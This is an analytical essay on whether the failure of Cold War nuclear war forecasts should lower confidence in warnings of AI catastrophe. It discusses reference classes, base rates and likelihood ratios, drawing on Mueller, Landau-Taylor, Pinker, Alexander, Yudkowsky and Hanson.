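# Cold War nuclear doom forecasts as a reference class for AI catastrophe

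## Reference classes, nuclear warnings and AI warnings

During the Cold War, many respected people said that nuclear war was near or certain. The economist Schelling (2005) recalled in *An Astonishing Sixty Years* that the novelist C. P. Snow had called it a "mathematical certainty" within a decade unless the nuclear powers disarmed drastically. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) quotes Hans Morgenthau, a prominent scholar of international relations, who wrote in 1979 that he did not believe anything could prevent nuclear war.

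The nuclear war that forecasters predicted did not happen. Respected people, some of them at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, now say that AI may end humanity. Whether the failure of the nuclear forecasts should lower confidence in the AI forecasts depends partly on what happened between 1945 and today, and partly on how far a forecaster can reason from one danger to another.

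### Nuclear weapons since 1945

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a second on Nagasaki three days later. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 140,000 people by the end of that year and the Nagasaki bomb about 70,000, according to the Associated Press's *Hiroshima observes 81st atomic bomb anniversary, calls for a nuclear-free world* (2026). The American monopoly lasted four years, until the first Soviet atomic test, which a PBS timeline dates to 29 August 1949.

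The hydrogen bomb came next. It gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. According to a history text from Austin Community College, the United States tested one in 1952 and the Soviet Union followed in 1953, but the Atomic Archive timeline uses the term "true fusion device" only for a later Soviet test, of 1.6 megatons. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 58-megaton bomb, with several thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It is still the largest man-made explosion.

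A year later the two countries confronted each other directly over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Atomic Archive timeline dates the Cuban Missile Crisis to 16–28 October 1962 and describes it as the closest the world has come to nuclear war. The political scientist Nye (2023) writes in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two, but did not necessarily mean an unlimited nuclear war. The crisis ended in a compromise that included the quiet removal of American missiles from Turkey. In 1963 the two governments set up a hotline between their capitals and joined Britain in a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Nye thinks war was less likely in 1963 because the high risk of war in 1962 had taught the leaders something, or at least terrified them.

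Tension rose again at the end of the 1970s. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, American and Soviet leaders held no summit until 1985, and millions of people demonstrated for a freeze on nuclear arsenals. Nye describes a widespread belief in those years that disaster was close. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Within about six years, Soviet control of eastern Europe, the division of Germany and the Soviet Union itself had all ended. Mueller stresses how little violence there was between the great powers during these changes.

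Nuclear weapons remained after the Cold War ended. According to Nye, the world's stock of warheads fell from a peak of about fifty thousand to about thirteen thousand in 2023, held by nine states. No state has used one in war since Nagasaki.

### The claim about AI

Those who warn about AI expect developers to build systems more capable than people at most tasks, and fear that people will be unable to control them. The outcome could be human extinction or a permanent loss of control, in which people survive but no longer decide their own future. The term "AI catastrophe" covers both. Misuse is a separate worry, in which the AI follows the instructions of users who want to do harm.

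The comparison with nuclear war comes from the AI warnings themselves. In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that the world should give reducing the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, quotes the statement to criticise the analogy.

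More recent warnings include numerical estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for human extinction from AI within the next decade. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) reports the estimate but does not share the fear. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. A reader can therefore reject the extinction forecast and still think AI is very dangerous, and evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others.

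### How forecasters use past cases

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not might have a 60% credence that it will rain.

To form a credence about something new, a forecaster can look for a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to help estimate its probability. For a family about to renovate its kitchen, the reference class could be the neighbours' kitchen renovations. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within the class. If four of the ten neighbours went over budget, the base rate of overspending is 40%. The family takes the outside view if it starts from this figure, and the inside view if it instead adds up the cost of the cupboards, tiles and labour.

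In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes learning the difference on a team that set out to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making in Israel in the 1970s. After about a year, Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked one member, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, that the others had needed seven to ten more years, and that the present team was slightly below average. Until then, Fox had also expected to finish in about two years and had never used the other teams' experience to judge this team's prospects. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

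Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this case a fluke and does not offer it as proof. His general argument is that plans go wrong in many ways, each too unlikely to foresee, and a record of past cases includes their combined effect without anyone having to list them. The forecaster uses the base rate as an anchor and adjusts it for the details of the case. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York would start from the average for women in the city, and guess higher on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team.

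People seldom do this unprompted. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) found that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and the journalist Dan Gardner later advised forecasters to assume that nothing is wholly unique and to ask how often "things of this sort happen in situations of this sort" (summarised in Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*).

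Tetlock and Gardner drew on a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, in which teams gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reviews the winning team's results. Some of the team's forecasters had taken a short training course and noted which of its techniques they used for each prediction. Where they noted comparison classes, their average Brier score, an error measure on which lower is better, was 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next best technique. This is a correlation, and the forecasters may have used comparison classes when a question was easy to compare with others. Most of the questions also concerned events no more than about a year ahead, and Tetlock's earlier research had found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years.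 The evidence for starting from base rates is therefore good, but it comes from short-range questions of a familiar kind, unlike questions about the future of AI.

How far new evidence should move an estimate from its base rate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone in a windowless office thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and a colleague comes in with a wet umbrella. If wet umbrellas are twenty times as common on rainy days as on dry ones, the likelihood ratio is twenty, so the odds of rain go from 1:1 to 20:1 and the probability rises from 50% to about 95%. Wristwatches are equally common in both kinds of weather, so seeing the colleague wearing one would have a likelihood ratio of one and leave the probability at 50%. Much of the disagreement over the nuclear record is about whether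 its likelihood ratio is far from one, as with the umbrella, or close to one, as with the wristwatch.

### One case, many classes

A well-known weakness of the outside view is that any case belongs to many classes at once, and the base rates of those classes can differ enormously. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem affect the main interpretations of probability, including the one based on personal credence as well as the one based on frequency.

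*Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how far to trust climate scientists. The author reasons that they deserve a great deal of trust as members of mainstream science, but that as forecasters of doom they belong with the people who predicted mass famine from overpopulation. One commenter gives the simpler example of a hiker who meets a bear, which is both a land mammal, most of which are harmless, and a large predator, most of which are not. Another commenter calls such disputes "reference class tennis", since each side keeps answering the other's class with one of its own. The author thought they could be settled only where the parties agree on the class before they look at the result, which planners can do for the costs of public works but nobody did for AI.

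In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff shows that estimates of the risk of human extinction from superhuman AI over fifty years depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Treating AI as a newly intelligent species, like humans arriving on continents full of large animals, gives an average estimate of about 6.7%. Treating it as a threatening invention gives about 3.9%, and grouping it with known extinction risks such as asteroids and supernovae gives about 0.005%. Different ways of combining all the classes give anything from one in ten thousand to one in six by 2070. The choice of outcome also matters. Estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control are much higher, from 5% to 60%.

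Freitas-Groff still thinks the exercise is worthwhile, because some classes are more plausible than others and because it shows which comparison someone must rely on to get a high or low estimate. But nobody has ever observed a human extinction, so the estimate for inventions depends heavily on the probability assumed before counting any cases.

A commenter on the LessWrong post offers a remedy from the philosophical literature, which is to intersect the classes and use the smaller, more relevant one that remains. This helps explain why nuclear weapons come up so often in arguments about AI. Very few inventions have led prominent scientists to warn of the end of civilisation, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. But a class this narrow has hardly any members, and a base rate from one or two cases is a weak starting point for a forecast.

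### Events, technologies and warners

The Cold War would have ended the same way whether or not AI is dangerous, so its outcome can be relevant to AI only through some feature the two cases share. People who draw the comparison have at least three different shared features in mind.

Some writers compare events, taking forecast catastrophes as the reference class and asking how often they happened. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the population bomb, peak oil and other disasters that never arrived, and places the fear of AI among them. However, it treats nuclear war as the one existential risk that was real. A genuine danger may never lead to disaster, so counting how many forecast disasters occurred cannot distinguish genuine dangers from imaginary ones.

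Others compare the technologies by how they do harm, who controls them, and what has limited their use. Two restraints come up constantly in the nuclear case. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. The nuclear taboo is the convention, built up since 1945, that states do not use nuclear weapons in war; Schelling notes that US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was already complaining about it in 1953. The years without nuclear war are encouraging if similar restraints can work for AI, but otherwise they may have little to do with it.

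The third comparison, and Mueller's main interest, is between the people who give the warnings. Experts and public intellectuals forecast a nuclear catastrophe with great confidence, and one can ask how good their judgment was and whether today's AI researchers resemble them. Mueller also points out that the people warning about AI have been more careful than Morgenthau was, since someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can claim to have been 90% right if the decade passes without it.

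The three comparisons can lead to different conclusions. A person might decide that Cold War intellectuals were poor forecasters and so trust AI researchers a little less. The same person could also think that a bomb, which does nothing until someone uses it, is a bad guide to software that acts on its own.

There are three positions on the comparison. The first, which Mueller holds, is that people should be less confident in the warnings about AI because the nuclear warnings did not come true. The second is that the two cases differ too much for the nuclear record to be strong evidence either way. CISAC, which calls the analogy misleadingly simple, leans toward this view. The third is that the world survived the Cold War through luck or hard work and cannot count on either again, so the record is itself a warning. Schelling, who was not writing about AI, called the sixty years without the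 use of nuclear weapons a stunning achievement "or, if not achievement, what stunning good fortune".

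## The case that the nuclear record should lower the probability of AI catastrophe

Mueller's view of the AI warnings belongs to a wider argument about false alarms, parts of which several writers defend. The strongest version of that argument follows.

1. For about a century, respected people have warned repeatedly that a new technology would soon destroy civilisation.
2. They have been wrong every time, including about nuclear war.
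3. People raise and believe such warnings for reasons, such as the appeal of a dramatic story, that would operate whether or not the danger was real.
4. The warnings about AI show the same signs.
5. They are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and anyone who has taken them at face value should have a lower credence in AI catastrophe.

The argument supports a modest conclusion, in that someone who started at 20% might come down to 10% or 5%, and 5% would still be an alarming probability of human extinction. It also applies mainly to people who are worried because experts are worried. A reader who has worked through the technical case for AI risk and found it convincing has other evidence. The record of past alarms affects that evidence only if the habits of mind behind those alarms also made a weak technical case look strong.

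A short version of this argument appeared in Reason magazine after Elon Musk and hundreds of others signed an open letter about the risks of AI. The writer recalls failed predictions, including a petroleum geologist's 2002 warning that oil production would peak around 2022 and might lead to human extinction, and concludes that readers should be skeptical of fears about AI.

### From poison gas to AI

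After armies used chemical weapons on a large scale in the First World War, Mueller recounts, a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Armies hardly used gas in that war. H. G. Wells then announced that the end of life was close at hand, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected still worse wars to follow. Later examples include Morgenthau's 1979 forecast and Jonathan Schell's 1982 best-seller, *The Fate of the Earth*. After the Cold War, the alarm shifted to the rise of Japan, then to China and international terrorism. Mueller argues that as those fears subsided, alarmists had only AI left to warn about.

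The politician in the first case on this list was Stanley Baldwin, and the fuller quotation in Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) shows that he was speaking about aircraft. The Second World War did bring the bombing of cities that Baldwin feared. Landau-Taylor puts the war's death toll at around seven percent of Europe's population, about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War. Baldwin was right about the kind of harm but wrong about its scale. Cases like this are a reason to doubt claims about the end of civilisation, but a much weaker reason to doubt claims about very great harm.

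Mueller's main point about the nuclear case is that the dangerous rivalries ended peacefully. A forecaster who treated the rivalry as permanent could not have foreseen this. The international system also proved stable, though Morgenthau had thought it too unstable to last. Mueller endorses a New York Times editorial's argument that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. This is encouraging, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the essay. If safety depended on a decision, the danger may have been real until someone made it, and the warnings may have helped.

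Mueller's earlier book *Atomic Obsession* (2010) argues that nuclear weapons had far less influence on history than people suppose. It holds that the victors of 1945 were broadly content with the world as it was, and that the memory of the Second World War gave leaders reason enough to avoid a third, even without the bomb. It also argues that most countries never wanted nuclear weapons, and that fear of them led to wasteful and sometimes harmful policies. Surviving a danger does not show that it was small, but the book gives separate reasons to think the risk of major war was. If such a war was always unlikely, the Cold War forecasters misjudged the risk, and today's AI forecasters may be misjudging theirs. President Kennedy's reported estimate of the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis is evidence against this view.

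Mueller objects that a safe decade could not refute the 10% estimate. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and writer Tim Harford (2026) suggests that people make up such figures because the question is too complicated to think through.

The arithmetic partly supports this complaint. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction this decade at 10% and another puts it at zero. The first gives a safe decade a probability of 90%, and the second gives it 100%. If the decade passes safely, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, so a listener who had thought the two equally likely to be right would lower the first forecaster's chance of being right from 50% to about 47%. One safe decade therefore does little to show which forecaster is right. Nobody can check extinction forecasts the way weather forecasts can be checked, by seeing whether it rains on about ten of every hundred days given a 10%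 chance of rain.

However, the same is true of a sceptic's forecast of 0.1%. A decade without catastrophe would not refute it either, and nobody would be left to correct it after a catastrophe. The complaint is a good reason to give any such number little weight, but not to favour a low number over a high one.

### How a fear of doom spreads and fades

Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, tries to explain why these fears keep coming back. The fears are fairly recent. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of technological doom during the Industrial Revolution or in the late 19th century, when trains, mass production and electric light changed daily life in the cities. Some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The fear became popular after the First World War. After the Second World War, people began to expect that one particular technology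 would destroy civilisation within their lifetimes.

According to Landau-Taylor, the successful fears have followed a similar course. Each starts with a sound argument about an extreme case, such as that enough radioactive cobalt, spread over the whole Earth, would kill everyone outside a shelter. Some intellectuals then describe how the disaster could happen within a decade or two, which requires less well-supported assumptions. The careful ones state those assumptions and present the scenario as one possibility, so events never prove them wrong. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenario without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the disaster and then loses interest, usually even though no one has refuted the original argument.

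Nuclear fears went through this cycle more than once. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of a "cobalt bomb" that would leave lethal fallout for years. Nobody built one, and weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. The fear lasted a decade or two. In the 1980s people began to fear nuclear winter instead, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cause worldwide famine. Landau-Taylor thinks that smoke from the Gulf War oil fires of 1991 and the Canadian wildfires of 2017 was evidence against the models, but that people lost interest mostly because the Cold War had ended. Researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be, and no nuclear war has tested either theory. If a fear can spread for reasons unrelated to the danger, it can also fade for such reasons, and then the fact that it faded isn't evidence that it was mistaken.

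The idea that artificial minds might replace people is old, and stories of robot uprisings go back to a 1920 play. In Landau-Taylor's view, writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential of those who predict extinction by AI, have lent intellectual authority to the claim that it could happen soon. Landau-Taylor considers the step from "possible" to "soon" unjustified and cites *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, as an example. Readers took the title as a prediction. *AI 2027* then added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, and that its median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032.

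Such caveats are hard to interpret because careful and evasive forecasters both hedge. Mueller faults Morgenthau for being certain and those who warn about AI for being cautious, and Landau-Taylor observes that cautious writers are never publicly wrong. If confidence and caution both count as signs of a false alarm, every warning will show at least one sign, so finding one in the AI warnings is no evidence against those warnings.

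Landau-Taylor still thinks that technology becomes more destructive over time, and does not conclude that the fear of AI is groundless. Landau-Taylor wants people to judge each forecast on its technical merits and to insist on an argument with no missing steps. On this account, the nuclear record should reduce confidence mainly in the claim that catastrophe is near, and much less in the claim that it is possible.

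### Pinker on Y2K and nuclear war

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker also thinks that people are too ready to believe in doom, but he distinguishes nuclear war from AI. In a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he compares extinction by AI to the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong, even in countries that had not prepared.

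The unprepared countries make Y2K an unusually clear case. Without them, it would have been hard to disprove a claim by the programmers that their repairs had prevented a disaster. The Cold War has no such comparison group, since nobody can observe how it would have gone without deterrence, treaties or protest.

Pinker treats nuclear war differently. He describes it, along with climate change, as "real and nowhere near being solved", and recalls dangerous brinkmanship that the world survived. His essay therefore supports discounting alarm in general, because people overestimate vivid dangers, but not the claim that the fear of nuclear war was baseless. He adds that the Y2K panic does not mean every warning of catastrophe is a false alarm.

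Pinker's doubts about AI come mostly from the inside view. Pinker argues that intelligence and the wish to dominate go together in humans because of how humans evolved, and that a designed system need not combine them. Pinker also argues that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not be foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. Neither argument depends on past predictions of nuclear war. The essay also discusses the harm done by false alarms, such as the fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" that helped start the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. That harm is a good reason to be careful about raising alarms, but it isn't evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

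Émile P. Torres, a writer on human extinction who then published as Phil Torres, checked part of the book chapter line by line in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. One criticism that bears directly on the discount concerns Pinker's claim that two biases tend to inflate estimates of risk: people judge events more likely when examples come easily to mind, and they give bad news more weight than good. Torres looked up the pages Pinker cites and found no mention of either bias. Torres also lists biases that lower estimates of risk, including the observation selection effect, which arises because people can look back only on histories that left observers alive.

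Torres also criticizes the Y2K passage. The newspaper article that Pinker drew on also reported legitimate concerns about Y2K, and said that lessons from the repairs helped financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Torres also objects to Pinker's use of a remark by Eric Zencey, a political economist, about the seductiveness of apocalyptic thinking. Zencey told Torres that people had taken the remark out of context to suggest that he did not believe in an ecological apocalypse.

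Pinker replied in an email, which the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Pinker wrote that the quotations were apt sayings and did not imply that the people quoted agreed with the book. Zencey had also told Pinker that the seductiveness of apocalyptic thinking "doesn't make it wrong", and Pinker accepted this. He thereby granted that people can hold a belief for bad reasons and still be right, which matters more than the dispute over quotation.

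In the same email, Pinker wrote that most AI researchers dismissed the existential threat, which is no longer true. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

Pinker's expectations about AI have also held up poorly. In *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), he called an AI that would displace humans a "sci-fi fantasy" and reported that many experts thought deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, had hit a wall. Progress continued, and Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, mentions that an OpenAI system recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem in fluid dynamics. Reassuring forecasts have been wrong too, so anyone who discounts alarming forecasts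 for past errors should also discount reassuring ones.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, stands by the claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Pinker's much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), followed in November. It takes its title from a 1959 comic song about nuclear war, and it ridicules *AI 2027* and Alexander's estimates that the chance of human extinction is between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also notes that both men want governments to regulate AI and neither wants a ban.

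### Incentives, culture and psychology

The false-alarm argument requires causes of alarm that do not depend on the danger, and critics of the AI warnings have proposed several. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball describes the threat to humanity as a story that the AI industry imposes. Alexander lists the motives that people attribute to the companies for warning of extinction: to make their products sound powerful enough to be worth buying, to distract from present harms, and to encourage strict rules that could keep smaller competitors out.

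Alexander's evidence against this explanation is strong. Most of the researchers in the survey were academics with no company affiliation, and company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. But warnings can bring rewards other than money, and professors can gain these as easily as executives can. Pinker points out that commentators who predict disaster seem serious and responsible, while calmer ones seem complacent.

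Cultural explanations focus on shared stories and assumptions. Pinker mentions the old plot in which technology punishes its makers, from Prometheus to Frankenstein, and counts more than 250 films about the end of the world. In a narrower version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accuses the community most worried about AI of starting from a couple of assumptions and reasoning abstractly from there, adding one dubious assumption after another.

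Torres disagrees with Pinker but also offers a cultural account. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) describes an "existential mood", a public mood that depends on people's assumptions about whether human extinction is possible, how probable it is and how soon it could come. Such a mood can change for good reasons. People who began to think extinction possible after 1945 were responding partly to the invention of the hydrogen bomb. Fears that look alike as cultural events can also differ greatly in merit. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (2024), Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of these fears, separates panics that rested on poor science, such as the fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, from the nuclear fears of the Cold War, which had a real basis.

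Big Think's *Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come* compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and attributes both men's forecasts to an evolved tendency to see impending doom where there is none. This may be part of the explanation, but a tendency that all humans share cannot explain why people fear AI in this way and did not fear railways.

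### When alarm is evidence

Even if these explanations are largely right, alarm can still be evidence of danger. It is uninformative only if it is about as common without danger as with it. For example, a nervous dog barks at strangers, including burglars, because it is nervous, but its barking is still good evidence of a burglar if it barks at only one postman in thirty. If it barks at every postman too, the barking doesn't help identify who is at the door.

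The difference can be large. Suppose a person gives a new technology a 2% chance of being catastrophically dangerous before hearing from any experts, and experts would raise the alarm about 90% of dangerous technologies. How much an alarm should raise that 2% then depends on how often experts raise one about harmless technologies. These figures are invented to show the range.

| Share of harmless technologies that cause alarm | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after the alarm |
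|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 2% |
| 30% | 3 | about 6% |
| 3% | 30 | about 38% |

Even in the top row the alarm is no evidence of safety. It leaves the person at 2%, where they started.

A list of failed doom forecasts cannot show which row is closest to the truth, because it contains only technologies that caused alarm. One would also have to count the harmless technologies that caused none. Landau-Taylor's history includes a few, such as trains, mass production and electric light, which arrived without any popular fear that they would end the world. The more such technologies there are, the better an alarm is as evidence of danger.

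Landau-Taylor mentions several dangers that specialists raised but the public largely ignored, such as engineered pandemics and self-replicating nanomachines, and thinks that activists' skill and the story's appeal helped determine which fears caught on. If so, a fear's popularity is poor evidence of danger, but specialists' alarm could be better evidence.

The nuclear warnings belong in the first column of the table, as alarms about a harmless technology, only if Mueller is right that a major war was never likely. If Pinker and Harper are right that the danger was real, the case for lowering the probability of AI catastrophe has to rest on other examples, such as overpopulation and Y2K.

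## The case that the nuclear record says little about AI

Even if Mueller is right and the Cold War forecasters feared a war that was never likely, this would not show that today's AI researchers are wrong, since they are different people talking about a different technology. Some critics think the false-alarm argument never properly connects the nuclear forecasts to the AI ones.

### One mistaken fear

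Alexander made this objection in a 2024 essay, *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument*, which responded to an online thread about the history of coffee. The thread's author suggested that because kings and queens once feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and coffee turned out to be safe, AI will be safe too. Alexander could not see how the conclusion followed. Someone has wrongly believed that halibut are not fish, but nobody would infer from this that AI is a fish. A mistaken fear shows only that fears can be mistaken, which everyone already knew.

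Alexander considers two possible versions of the argument from failed forecasts and objects to both. The first is that most technologies turn out well, but people also cite failed forecasts about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. The second is that forecasts of the world's end have always been wrong, but the usual examples were forecasts of mass death, which has happened several times, including in the Black Death and the Second World War. Alexander adds that even the fear of coffee had some basis, because people organising in coffee houses contributed to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution.

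A more promising version of the argument uses coffee as a reminder of other false alarms, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and draws the rule of thumb that worries usually come to nothing. But people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which killed or poisoned many people. Using the rule therefore requires showing that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thinks that nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible to show. Arguments from bias have the same problem, since people may be prone both to worry too much and to ignore problems that are frightening or expensive to fix.

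How someone found the example also matters. Alexander imagines someone arguing that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. If a hundred things matter as much as tanks, even the weaker side will be ahead on some of them, and an advocate will find one to cite.

Suppose that either 90 or 10 of the last hundred alarms were false, and nobody knows which. An advocate who searches all hundred for a false alarm will find one in either case, so the discovery has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favors neither. An alarm picked at random would be false 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, so finding that it was false has a likelihood ratio of 9. The value of the coffee story as evidence therefore depends on how it was chosen.

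Nuclear war is a better example than coffee because the warnings about it were much more like the warnings about AI. It counts as one real observation if it was chosen for its resemblance to AI, without regard to how it turned out. Anyone who chose it because the forecasts failed would be doing what the advocate with the tanks did.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Alexander concedes that people who worry about AI argue this way too. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, tells a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Less than twenty-four hours later, Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, which made it possible. Alexander had liked the story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible, but then noticed that it had the same form as the coffee argument.

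Both arguments rely on a single error instead of an error rate, so a reader who rejects one for that reason must also reject the other. If Rutherford's mistake should make people doubt those who dismiss superintelligence, then Morgenthau's should make them doubt those who predict catastrophe. Experts who call something impossible are often right, as they were about perpetual motion machines.

Either story can refute a claim of complete certainty, but few people make such claims. Alexander doubts that a single case should even make anyone humbler. One person winning the lottery gives other ticket holders no reason to doubt that they will lose.

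### Counting true and false alarms

For health and environmental risks, researchers have tried to do the counting that Alexander asks for. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had listed, and judged them by what scientists learned later. J. W. Anderson's review in Resources of Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings that came from normal research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from government agents or citizen groups. Warnings pushed hard in the media were right about as often as the rest, which counts against treating a dramatic presentation as a sign of a false alarm.

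Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms or needless regulation. They confirmed only four: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, and for another third the evidence was still unsettled.

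This result depends heavily on definitions. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had regulated the supposed risk and later science gave high confidence that it did not exist. They therefore left out two cases on their list: the claimed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, which most people would call a false alarm, and the suspected link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, a critique of the 88-case study, also objected to the criteria for "real" risks. In Cox's view, highly uncertain risks could count as real under these criteria without any demonstrated harm, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

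The two counts suggest that a list of supposed false alarms may prove inaccurate when checked, but they do not provide a base rate for AI. Hazards that make some people ill are much more common than technologies that could end civilisation, so warnings about such technologies are probably right far less often than 18 times in 31.

Alexander's comparison also needs some refinement, because someone deciding whether to believe a warning needs to know what share of similar warnings came true. Tobacco counts towards that share because scientists warned about it and were right. A danger that nobody noticed in advance is evidence that a lack of warnings is a poor sign of safety, but it doesn't help in judging how far to trust a warning.

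### The outside view as a way to end an argument

A sceptic without a good base rate can still cite the experiments that favour the outside view, and conclude that forecasters should look at the record of failed doom forecasts and ignore technical arguments about AI. Yudkowsky objects to this in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, where he calls it an argument meant to stop people from offering more arguments.

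Yudkowsky accepts the experiments, including one in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline too. Anyone predicting when they will finish their next essay should therefore say one day before the deadline and ignore the students' plans. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel, because there are many past cases and the new one is as similar to them as they are to one another.

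Poison gas, overpopulation, Y2K and nuclear war have little in common with each other, and AI has little in common with any of them. On Yudkowsky's account, a sceptic who compares AI to these cases and calls it "the outside view" is treating an analogy as if it were as reliable as experiments on how long students take to finish homework. The analogy might still be good, but the sceptic has to explain why AI resembles the earlier cases in the ways that matter, which requires discussing how AI works.

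The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yudkowsky was criticising, replied in the comments. He had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and denied trying to end the discussion. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. People nearer the outside end describe a case by surface features that have proved useful elsewhere, while people nearer the inside end rely on hidden features and longer chains of inference. Hanson asked how well people had done in the past when they reasoned from abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

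A person can expect detailed arguments about future technology to be unreliable and still read them carefully. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against someone who only cites failed prophecies, but much weaker against Hanson.

The two had disagreed about this on a mailing list years earlier. Yudkowsky had written that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that comparisons can be useful without such close matches. He suggested looking at all the events that someone had predicted and called unprecedented, and counting how many happened. Yudkowsky replied that if a reference class isn't immediately obvious, a forecaster can't make one up and call the result an outside view.

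Hanson's suggestion is clever, because calling AI unique places it in a class with other things people have called unique. But that class would mix the predictions of cranks with those of whole research fields, so its base rate might be a poor guide to a warning that many specialists share.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky illustrates reference class tennis with three rival classes for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. One LessWrong writer had grouped the idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly always proved false. Hanson compared the explosion to four earlier jumps in the speed of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and estimated that after the next jump the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky, if forced to choose, would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design,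 two events after which the old patterns were no guide. Once the outcome is known, people will say that AI was obviously similar to whichever class it matched, but that doesn't help anyone who has to choose a class now.

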